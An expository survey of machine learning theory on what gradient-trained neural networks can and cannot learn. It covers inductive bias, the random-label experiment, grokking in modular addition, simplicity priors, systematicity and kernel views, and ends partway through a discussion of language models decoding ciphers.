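# What Neural Networks Trained by Gradient Descent Can and Cannot Learn from Data

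## What it means for a network to learn something from data

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Most current AI systems, including language models and image classifiers, are neural networks. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that adjusts them until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The field has its roots in the McCulloch–Pitts neuron and the perceptron, two simple models from the middle of the twentieth century. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's theoretical questions have changed since then. Researchers first asked which functions a simple model can represent, and later when learning from a finite sample carries over to new cases. With large networks, they also began to ask what internal representations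 form during training.

### Networks, loss and gradient descent

In the simplest design, the input, such as an image, is a list of numbers, x. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer takes those results as its input, and the last layer gives the output, which might be ten scores, one for each kind of object a picture could show. Units between the input and output are called hidden units. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, adds an operation called attention, which lets the computation at each position in a text use information from other positions.

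Write θ for all the weights together. The loss, L(θ), is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers on the training examples. A common choice is the squared difference between output and answer, summed over the examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way, and repeats:

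θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets their size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, because going through millions of examples for every step would be too slow. Language models learn from text in the same way, with a loss that is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

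Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. A low training error means little by itself, since a lookup table of those examples would have none. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard way to define success on new cases, which assumes that training examples and later examples come independently from one unknown process, the training distribution. The true risk of a network is the probability that it errs on a fresh example from that process. Researchers cannot calculate this directly, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the network's error on examples held back from training. A network generalises when it has both a low training error and a low test error.

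### Three conditions for acquiring knowledge

A network can learn something from data by gradient descent only if some setting of its weights represents it, the data distinguish it from the alternatives, and gradient descent finds such a setting in feasible time. Bernstein divided the problem in much the same way in a 2024 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asking whether a network that fits the data exists, whether one can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data.

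Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a network with a single hidden layer that approximates it as closely as one likes, provided the network can have enough hidden units. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explains why. With very large weights, a hidden unit behaves like a step, switching from 0 to 1 at some point. The difference between two steps is a bump, and the sum of enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

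The universal approximation theorem does not give the number of units needed for a given accuracy. Bernstein estimates it for one case, using rectangular bars instead of bumps. For a function of one input between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds L, an average error of ε takes about L/(2ε) bars. The number of units in his construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands of inputs. The theorem allows a network to be as large as needed, but real networks have a fixed size, which limits what they can compute. Halverson points out that a transformer of fixed depth performs a fixed number of serial steps in one pass, so it cannot solve inherently sequential problems unless it writes out intermediate steps.

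The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights. Hornik and colleagues acknowledged this in 1989 when they listed inadequate learning among the possible causes of failure in practice. AI sceptics make the same point today. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concedes that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, but argues that this does not settle whether training on finite data will reach the right function.

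Experiments support this. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven formal theories with the performance of trained transformers. Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. The latter often rely on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, which training may not find. On parity, the function that says whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, their transformers failed to fit even the training data. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, connect such failures to the weights that compute these functions, which fill so small a region of the space of possible weights that a random starting point almost surely misses it. What SGD can learn also depends on the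 choice of network. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) proves that SGD fails on some learnable functions under certain conditions, but also that a specially constructed network can learn by SGD whatever some efficient algorithm can learn.

### Six examples, four functions

The remaining condition, that the data determine the right answer, can fail even in a tiny problem. For example, there are eight strings of three bits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string. A network with eight hidden units can represent any of these functions, because Hornik and colleagues also proved that n hidden units can match any values at n points.

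Suppose the training data label 000, 010 and 100 as 0, and 001, 011 and 101 as 1. Each of these six labels halves the number of functions that still fit, which leaves four. They differ only on 110 and 111, the two strings without a label.

| Function that fits all six examples | Value at 110 | Value at 111 |
|---|---|---|
| The third bit | 0 | 1 |
| The third bit, but always 0 if the first two bits are both 1 | 0 | 0 |
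| The third bit, but always 1 if the first two bits are both 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The third bit, reversed if the first two bits are both 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would bet on the top row. Across the four functions, that bet gets two, one, one and zero answers right, for a total of four out of eight. Any other pair of guesses also gets four out of eight. Larger problems leave more functions to choose from. With n-bit inputs and m different labelled strings, 2^(2ⁿ − m) functions still fit the data. At n = 100, the full table has about 10³⁰ entries, and a million examples fill in only a tiny fraction of them.

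This is the simplest case of a "no free lunch" theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) review the general results in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over all binary classification problems. A later version applies to individual tasks instead of an average. For every learner, there is some task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly.

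Any learner that beats chance therefore has an inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one rule rather than to others that fit the data equally well. This bias can arise from gradient descent without anyone designing it. Take a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. All weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, every gradient step changes them by the same amount, so they end at (1, 1). On the new input (1, 0) the model then outputs 1, although the weights (2, 0) fit the example just as well and would have given 2. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed more generally that when a linear model is trained by SGD from zero, it reaches the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data exactly.

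Goldblum and colleagues dispute the practical force of the no-free-lunch theorems because the theorems average over problems that hardly ever occur. Uniformly random labels have less than a one in 500,000 chance of having a description 20 bits shorter than a plain list of them. Yet by using trained networks as part of the code, they compressed the labels of real datasets to well below the length of the plain list. They conclude that real problems and neural networks share a tendency towards compressible functions, a form of simplicity bias. The theorems still hold, since they never ruled out success on a restricted set of problems. They show that success requires the bias to match the problem, and the training examples alone cannot establish that match.

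### The random-label experiment

An older explanation of generalisation was based on capacity, the range of labellings that a class of functions can fit. If the class is too small to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues tested whether this could explain why neural networks generalise. They took CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and made a copy with random labels in place of the true ones. They then trained a small version of the image classifier Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, on each set without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

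| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, 9.78% is about what random guessing would give. Training on noise took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

Since the network and the training procedure were the same in both runs, capacity alone cannot explain why one generalised. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a limit on what SGD can reach does not explain it either. If SGD could reach only a small part of what the network can represent, training error on the random labels would have been high, and it was not. Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the labels. Training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with the share of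 random labels, so the networks learned the remaining regularity and memorised the exceptions.

Most explanations in the decade since this result rely on inductive bias, usually towards simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that classical theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and say they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. Zhang and colleagues had already found a case in which the less simple solution generalised better, judged by their candidate measure of simplicity, the norm of the solution. In a linear method for recognising handwritten digits, a preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

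### Distribution shift and data coverage

A good test score indicates that a network will do well on inputs from the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces later inputs, and inputs from a different process are out of distribution. Suppose the source of the three-bit strings never emits one that begins with 11. All four functions in the table then have zero training error and zero test error, no matter how many strings we hold out for testing. We can tell which function the network computes only if the inputs shift to a source that does emit such strings.

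Data coverage is how fully the training data contain the cases, parts and combinations that a later input requires. The six strings include a 1 in first position and a 1 in second position, but never both together, so they cover the parts of 110 but not the combination. Poor coverage and distribution shift often occur together, but they are different. A small sample can lack a case by chance even when the distribution has not shifted, and a shift can simply make a rare but covered case common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists distribution shift among the topics that raise questions beyond approximation, optimisation and generalisation.

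### What there is to learn, and how one can tell

A network needs different data to learn facts, rules and structure. A person's date of birth is a fact that can rarely be inferred from other facts, so a network can hardly give it unless the training data contain it. Addition is a rule, and a network that has learned it correctly adds numbers that never appeared together in the training data. Structure is the states and relations that generate the data, such as the positions on the board in a chess game recorded as a list of moves. In these terms, the random labels of 2016 were 50,000 facts that followed no rule.

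Researchers usually judge what a network has learned by its behaviour. To test whether it has learned a particular rule, they need inputs on which rival rules give different answers, such as 110 and 111 above. They can also examine the network's internals, since every weight and intermediate value can be measured, as Simon and colleagues emphasise. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. The experiments in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on randomly labelled images and then on fresh images. The earlier training helped in some conditions and hurt in others. Where it helped, the network had learned something useful about the images, even though its test answers after the random-label training could be no better than chance. Conversely, a researcher may be able to read a quantity off a network's internal values even though that quantity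 has no effect on the output.

### Three views

One view is that networks learn the simple rules behind their data. Its supporters would expect a network trained on the six strings to output the third bit for 110 and 111 too, and would expect such answers to be right for most problems that arise in practice. A second view is that networks are reliable only on inputs similar to their training data, so the answer for 110 becomes reliable once training includes enough strings in which the first two bits are both 1. A third view is that the data lack some of the necessary information. Six labels are consistent with four functions, whatever the learner, and deciding between them requires further observation.

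All of these views are compatible with good test scores on familiar inputs, but they differ on what happens with unfamiliar ones. If a network is wrong about 110, the cause may be its inductive bias, which a different architecture or training method could change. The training data may also have a gap that more varied examples would close. Or there may be no recorded data relevant to the question, in which case no change to the network will help.

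## The view that networks find the simple rules behind the data

The boldest version of this view is the program-synthesis hypothesis, which says that training a neural network amounts to searching for a short program that explains the data. Many researchers at leading AI laboratories hold it in some form. A program here means any computation built from simple pieces that each work on only a few inputs. In the three-bit example, the search would settle on "output the third bit" because it is a shorter program than "output the third bit, but reverse it if the first two bits are both 1".

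Supporters think that gradient descent, by making small adjustments to continuous weights, arrives at much the same solutions as a search that lists programs and tries them one at a time, but with far less computation. They concede that nobody has yet defined precisely what it means for a set of weights to contain a program, or explained why a local search should find short programs.

The hypothesis would explain two puzzles. One is why networks of practical size can handle images, when universal approximation can require exponentially many units. A network can reproduce any circuit of logic gates with a number of units that grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit, so a task with a compact program does not need an enormous network. The other is the result of the random-label experiment. The true labels of photographs follow from regularities such as the shapes of ears and wheels,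 but no program much shorter than a table of answers can produce random labels, and such a table does not help to label new images.

Some of the evidence comes from inside trained networks. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections in a version of the image classifier Inception. Units in its early layers respond to edges, and later units combine their outputs to detect curves, wheels and windows. A unit that responds to cars takes its input from units for wheels, windows and car bodies. Many later detectors use the same edge detectors, much as different parts of a program call the same subroutine.

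### Solomonoff induction as the ideal

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal search of this kind in 1964. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. A particular program of 20 bits then comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰. The probability that Solomonoff assigned to a sequence x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

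The sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, counting each program only up to the point where it has produced x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is P(x followed by 1) divided by P(x). Every program that fits the data contributes, but shorter programs contribute exponentially more.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the guarantee that makes this attractive. A predictor's score is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that occurred, so lower is better. If a rival predictor starts with weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total score exceeds the rival's by at most −log₂ w. A rival with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can therefore be ahead by at most 100 bits, even after a billion observations.

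Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove a related theorem about neural networks themselves. If a short program generates the data without noise, the network with the shortest description that fits enough examples will probably be right on new ones. This is because few networks have short descriptions. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ have descriptions of up to 100 bits, and a network that errs on 1% of cases fits 10,000 independent examples with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁴⁵. The chance that any of these short but faulty networks fits all the examples is thus below one in a trillion. In their main example, the labels state whether numbers between 1 and N are prime, and the error rate after n examples is at most a constant times (ln N)/n. The theorem does not show that gradient descent finds the shortest network.

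A more basic difficulty with Solomonoff's ideal is that no computer can run it. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that, for any predictor a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence on which the predictor never converges. The computer builds this sequence by always appending a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Supporters of program synthesis accept this and claim only that deep learning approximates the ideal.

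Sterkenburg replies that this claim is empty. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a language with a one-symbol command for "reverse the third bit if the first two are both 1", the odd rule in the three-bit example has the shorter program. Switching between universal languages changes all program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so the bound does not determine which rule is shortest for a given finite dataset. Any prediction method that a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's on some universal machine. The guarantee also does not depend on simplicity, because it holds as long as every rival has some weight in the mixture, however the weights are assigned.

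One answer is to fix a measure of simplicity in advance and test whether networks favour functions that score well on it. Goldblum and colleagues did something like this when they compressed the labels of real datasets. Sterkenburg agrees that such findings are interesting and possibly significant, but thinks they identify one particular inductive bias, which will suit some data and not others. The hypothesis then remains an empirical claim, without a universal guarantee.

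### Modular addition, from memorisation to a rule

The clearest case of a network finding a rule is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. With modulus 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then start again, so 3 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition with modulus 113. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%) and tested it on the rest.

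The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on pairs it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first reported such delayed generalisation in 2022, called it grokking. The training error had long been close to zero, so a better fit to the training pairs cannot explain the improvement.

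Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network computes. It first places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does this for several values of k, called frequencies. Its middle layers then combine the two numbers by the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

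Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by summing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the frequencies k. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

The sum 3 + 4 with modulus 5 can be done by hand in the same way. One step around the circle is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The formulas give a cosine of (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809 and a sine of (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These belong to the angle 144°, which is the position of 2. The readout with frequencies 1 and 2 looks like this:

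| Candidate answer | Cosine at frequency 1 | Cosine at frequency 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The cosines add up at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Using several frequencies helps because, with modulus 113, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting any of them from the output raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, so the network does use this method.

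The same analysis shows that the rule did not appear suddenly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the training loss with the five frequencies removed, which shows how far the network still depends on memorised pairs. They divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation**, up to about pass 1,400. The network fits the training pairs without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400. The network comes to depend on the trigonometric method, while accuracy on unseen pairs stays low.
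- **Cleanup**, up to about pass 14,000. The memorised answers fade and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, drove this. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the memorised table, so weight decay favours it once both fit the data. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, meaning a penalty or restriction that discourages complicated solutions. This makes the case weaker evidence about gradient descent itself, because part of the preference for simplicity came from the regularisation the researchers added. However, Thilak and colleagues have argued that grokking can also arise without explicit regularisation.

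A task can also have more than one rule for a network to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that some networks learn a different algorithm for modular addition, which they named "pizza", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) simplifies this picture by assuming that only two families of circuits matter for the loss, one that generalises and one that memorises.

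Another objection is that modular addition may be unrepresentative. Researchers can fully decode only small networks trained on neat tasks, and these may be the cases in which networks learn neat rules. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took much manual work and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Supporters answer that failing to find a program does not show that there is none. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running arcade games and could not recover how it worked, even though it was executing programs. This answer is fair, but it only weakens the objection, because if current methods cannot detect programs in most networks, the few clean cases are little evidence of how common programs are.

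### An exactly solvable case

Researchers can sometimes use theory to determine in advance whether a network will learn a rule. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) designed a network for modular arithmetic that receives the numbers a and b as complex numbers x and y on a circle, so that multiplying x and y adds their angles. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of x and y and raises it to a fixed power k.

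For k = 2, a hidden unit computes (ux + vy)² = u²x² + 2uvxy + v²y². The three terms contain the circle positions of 2a, a + b and 2b. The network can therefore compute any of these sums, but it can't compute a + 2b with any choice of weights or number of hidden units. In general, for small non-negative whole numbers m and n, it can compute ma + nb if and only if m + n = k.

Kam and colleagues trained the network with modulus 97 on 39 tasks, using five values of k and three random starts, for a total of 585 runs. The condition predicted that 510 runs would fail and 75 would succeed. All 510 failed, and 74 of the 75 succeeded. The exception, a + 5b with k = 6, succeeded after longer training with a limit on the size of the gradient steps.

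No run showed memorisation or grokking. The network in the solvable model cannot store arbitrary answers, so it either learns the whole function or fails even on its training pairs. On the same tasks, a standard network memorised all the training pairs, and on the harder tasks it generalised 3,700 to 7,500 steps after memorising them. The results for the solvable model show that gradient descent reliably finds a rule when no other solution exists, but they do not test whether it finds a rule rather than a lookup table when both are possible.

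The model also illustrates Sterkenburg's point about language, because what counts as a simple rule here depends on the encoding of the input. To a person, a − b is about as simple as a + b, but this network would need k = 97 to compute a − b. When Kam and colleagues let the network learn its own positions for the numbers, it mastered 38 of the 39 tasks for every k and failed only on the product ab.

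In another experiment, they added a narrow layer to a standard network and trained it on modular addition. When the layer had a width of 1 or 2, the network could not fit the training data, and at 4 or 8 it memorised the data without generalising. From 16 upwards it grokked, and the typical delay fell from 15,000 steps at width 16 to 5,250 at width 128. The network learned the rule sooner when it had more capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger networks simply memorise more.

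### Simplicity before any training

Supporters of this view point to a source of simplicity besides weight decay, a bias that exists before training starts. The view would be much weaker without it. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2019 that a network with randomly drawn weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues developed the argument in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

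A single unit with three input bits shows the effect. Its three weights are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and it outputs 1 if the weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. With probability 1/8, all three weights are negative and the output is 0 for every string. If all 256 functions of three bits were equally likely, this constant function would have a probability of only 1/256.

Of the four functions that fit the six labelled strings, the unit computes "the third bit" in about 2.7% of random draws of its weights and "the third bit, but always 0 if the first two bits are both 1" in about 1.5%. It cannot compute the other two. If one keeps only the draws that fit all six labels, about 65% of them compute the third bit. This is Bayesian reasoning, with the random draw as the prior and the labels as the evidence.

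Mingard and colleagues did the equivalent for fully connected networks that compute functions of several bits. According to Sterkenburg, they measured the complexity K of each function by how well the standard Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm can shorten its list of outputs. The probability of drawing a function roughly followed 2^(−K), so a function whose description is 10 bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely. Other measures of complexity gave similar results, which partly answers the complaint that "simple" has no fixed meaning. Changing the distribution of the random weights also made little difference, but it does matter for the single unit above. If that unit's weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the two functions are equally likely, at 1 in 48 each.

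Drawing weights at random differs from training them, but Chatterjee and Sudijono cite two studies that found a similar preference for simplicity in networks trained by gradient descent. However, gradient descent often fails to find some functions with very short descriptions, such as parity. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior would help to explain generalisation if it matches the structure of real data. Where it does not match, the same preference for simplicity can select a wrong rule.

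### Do different networks arrive at the same solution?

If training finds the rules behind the data, networks that start from different random weights, or have different architectures, should end up alike. Simon and colleagues report that this often happens. Different architectures reach comparable performance on many tasks, and they form surprisingly similar internal representations, even when trained on different datasets. Researchers can often translate the internal values of one image model into those of another with a linear map. The early layers of image networks also develop edge filters that resemble the responses of cells in the visual cortex of primates. Some researchers go further and propose that capable models converge on a shared description of reality, an idea known as the Platonic representation hypothesis.

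The similarity has other possible causes. Many models learn from overlapping data by nearly the same method, so they may share the data's biases as well as its truths. Engineers sometimes train for similarity directly, as they did with CLIP, a model trained to give matching pictures and captions similar representations. Even someone with a perfect description of the world must choose which details to keep. Physicists, for example, average over some details of molecular motion when they derive the laws of heat, and an observer with other purposes might average over different ones. Supporters can make the weaker claim that networks converge on a small family of related solutions instead of a single one, which would also accommodate the different algorithms that Zhong and colleagues found for modular addition.

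### Correct outputs with disorganised internals

Similar outputs can come from very different computations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so every hidden unit's activity can also be shown as a picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from a set of 15, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the underlying networks. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by SGD to reproduce the skull, using an equivalent architecture and new random starting weights.

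In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight might widen the mouth or close an eye, but the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes the same regularity several times in unconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with unrelated features.

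Kumar and colleagues suspect the same flaw in language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but each time counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. Its successor, GPT-4, did not make this mistake. They point out that GPT-4 may have one procedure for adding, or its training may have covered more cases. One pair of questions is weak evidence in any case.

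The skull is a stronger result, and it refutes the idea that a perfect fit implies an orderly computation. Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they recombined the units' activity mathematically and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. These checks address the objection that the order is spread across units and is missed by looking at one unit at a time. Still, the test is unfavourable to gradient descent in one respect, because the training data included every point of the picture and the network never had to use symmetry to fill in a missing part.

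SGD may not be the cause either. When Woolley and Stanley had the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder match a fixed target image in an earlier experiment, it also produced bloated networks. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters more. The ancestors of the evolved skull were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, whereas SGD was trained on the finished image from the start.

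Later work suggests that researchers can influence the outcome. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent does find well-organised solutions to such image tasks, but only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a term to the loss that rewards unified representations. In transformers, this cut the number of steps needed to grok more than tenfold compared with weight decay alone, and more than a hundredfold without weight decay.

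More varied data might have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually starts computing their common symmetry only once. They consider it equally possible that more examples would only produce more fragments with a lower loss, and they leave the experiment to others.

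## The view that networks reach only as far as their training data

Kumar and colleagues' trained network drew every point of the skull correctly, but it computed the two symmetric halves separately instead of using one computation for both. Some researchers think this is typical. In their view, a network does well where its training examples are dense and fails where they run out, and good coverage can make it look as if the network has learned a rule. The argument predates today's networks and began as a dispute about the human mind.

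### Systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain thinking with neural networks. They observed that human abilities come in connected groups, a property they called systematicity. By their definition, as given in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), anyone who can understand aRb, a statement in which R relates a to b, can necessarily understand bRa. For example, almost nobody understands "John loves Mary" without also understanding "Mary loves John".

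A system that works with symbols explains this easily. It has one place for the lover and another for the loved, and any name can go in either. A network has no such places unless someone or something creates them, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023) illustrates with the same sentence. If one unit stands for John, one for "loves" and one for Mary, the same three units are active for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Separate units for John as actor and Mary as patient remove the ambiguity, but Mary as actor then needs another unit, and what the network has learned about Mary in one role does not carry over to the other. The scheme also fails when the network represents two beliefs at once, such as that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally, because six units are active and nothing shows who loves whom.

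Paul Smolensky replied that a network can bind names to roles by multiplication. For example, John could be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the actor role (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). Multiplying each number in a name by each number in its role gives a small grid. The grids for John as actor and Mary as patient add up to one with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), where the first column is John and the second is Mary. For "Mary loves John" the columns swap places, but John keeps the same numbers, so later layers can use what they have learned about him in either role. Even so, according to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), Smolensky accepted that symbolic systems are systematic almost automatically, while networks need considerable ingenuity to be so.

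Fodor and Pylyshyn also held that any network that succeeded would merely implement a symbol system, a claim that *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) treats as the other half of a dilemma for connectionists. It matters more for psychology than for the question of what networks can learn, because a network that comes to implement symbols through gradient descent has still learned the rule. The 1988 argument shows only that a general-purpose network has no built-in guarantee of systematicity, not that it cannot learn the rule. Any success must therefore come from the data, the training or a suitable design.

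### Identity outside the training space

In the late 1990s the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that networks generalise within their training space, the range of feature values that their examples cover, but do not extend a rule beyond it. His best-known example is the identity function, which returns its input. Marcus trained networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees 0010 copied as 0010 and 1010 as 1010 will copy 1111 as 1111, but the networks tended to output 1110.

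A four-bit network without hidden units shows why. Its last output is

o₄ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + c

and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the error multiplied by the input on that weight. In every even number x₄ is 0, so the gradient for w₄ is 0 too, and w₄ never moves. The target for o₄ is also always 0. If all weights start at zero, training on the eight even numbers produces a network that copies the first three bits and always ends with 0. On the eight odd numbers it gets 24 of the 32 bits right, but not a single whole number. Longer training makes no difference. Adding one odd number, 0001, to the training set does, because the only weights that fit all nine examples copy every bit.

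The identity function and the rule "copy the first three bits, then write 0" fit the even four-bit numbers equally well. People who prefer the identity function are therefore relying on their own inductive bias. Engineers can give a network the same bias by using one shared weight for every output, so that each oᵢ is w times xᵢ. Training on the first three bits then moves w to 1, and the network copies the last bit too. Image classifiers and transformers similarly reuse weights across positions.

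A defender of Marcus can answer that, in that case, the engineer supplied the rule and training only set a number. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues similarly that most techniques for improving systematicity in current systems are additions to architectures that neither favor nor hinder it. The defender's answer fairly describes the copying network, but it does not rule out learning from broader data. As the single odd number shows, a little extra coverage can be enough.

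### Networks as comparisons with their examples

A theorem by Pedro Domingos seems to turn such cases into a general law. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) concerns models that predict by comparing a new input x with each training example xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

The kernel K measures similarity, aᵢ is the weight given to example i, and b is a constant. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) describes one common kernel, a bell curve of the distance between two inputs, so the closest examples determine the answer. For an input far from all the examples, a machine with this kernel can only return b.

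Domingos proved that gradient descent leads to approximately this form whatever the network's architecture. Write y(x) for the output, ∇y(x) for its gradient with respect to the weights, and sᵢ for how fast the loss rises with the output on example i. The proof has three steps:

1. One step of training changes the weights by −η Σ sᵢ ∇y(xᵢ).
2. This changes the output on a new input x by about −η Σ sᵢ g(x, xᵢ), where g(x, xᵢ) = ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ). The value of g is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way.
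3. Adding up these changes gives the starting output plus one term for each training example. In that term, K is the total of g along the path of training, and aᵢ is the average of −sᵢ weighted by g.

The result becomes exact as the step size shrinks to zero. In the copying network, the similarity g for the last output is the number of positions in which both inputs have a 1, plus one for the constant c. The training examples are all even numbers, so none has a 1 in the last position, and 1110 and 1111 are equally similar to each of them. A network that starts from zero must therefore give 1110 and 1111 the same last bit.

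Domingos concluded that deep networks essentially store their examples and predict by similarity to them, but a model that predicts this way can still be right on inputs far from its examples. The earlier two-weight model, trained only on the example (1, 1), learned to output x₁ + x₂, which is also the value of g. Given (100, 100), it outputs 200, the correct sum for an input a hundred times as large as its only example.

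The weights aᵢ raise another difficulty. In an ordinary kernel machine they are constants, and the user usually chooses the kernel beforehand. In Domingos's formula, training determines both the weights and the kernel, and aᵢ also varies with x because it is an average weighted by g(x, xᵢ). This freedom lets the formula describe both a network that has found a rule and one that has memorised a table. How far a network generalises beyond its training data depends on g, and the theorem gives little information about g.

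### When the answer is probable text

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can keep the rule the same and vary how familiar the answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. One task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, decoded 51% of probable messages correctly and 13% of improbable ones.

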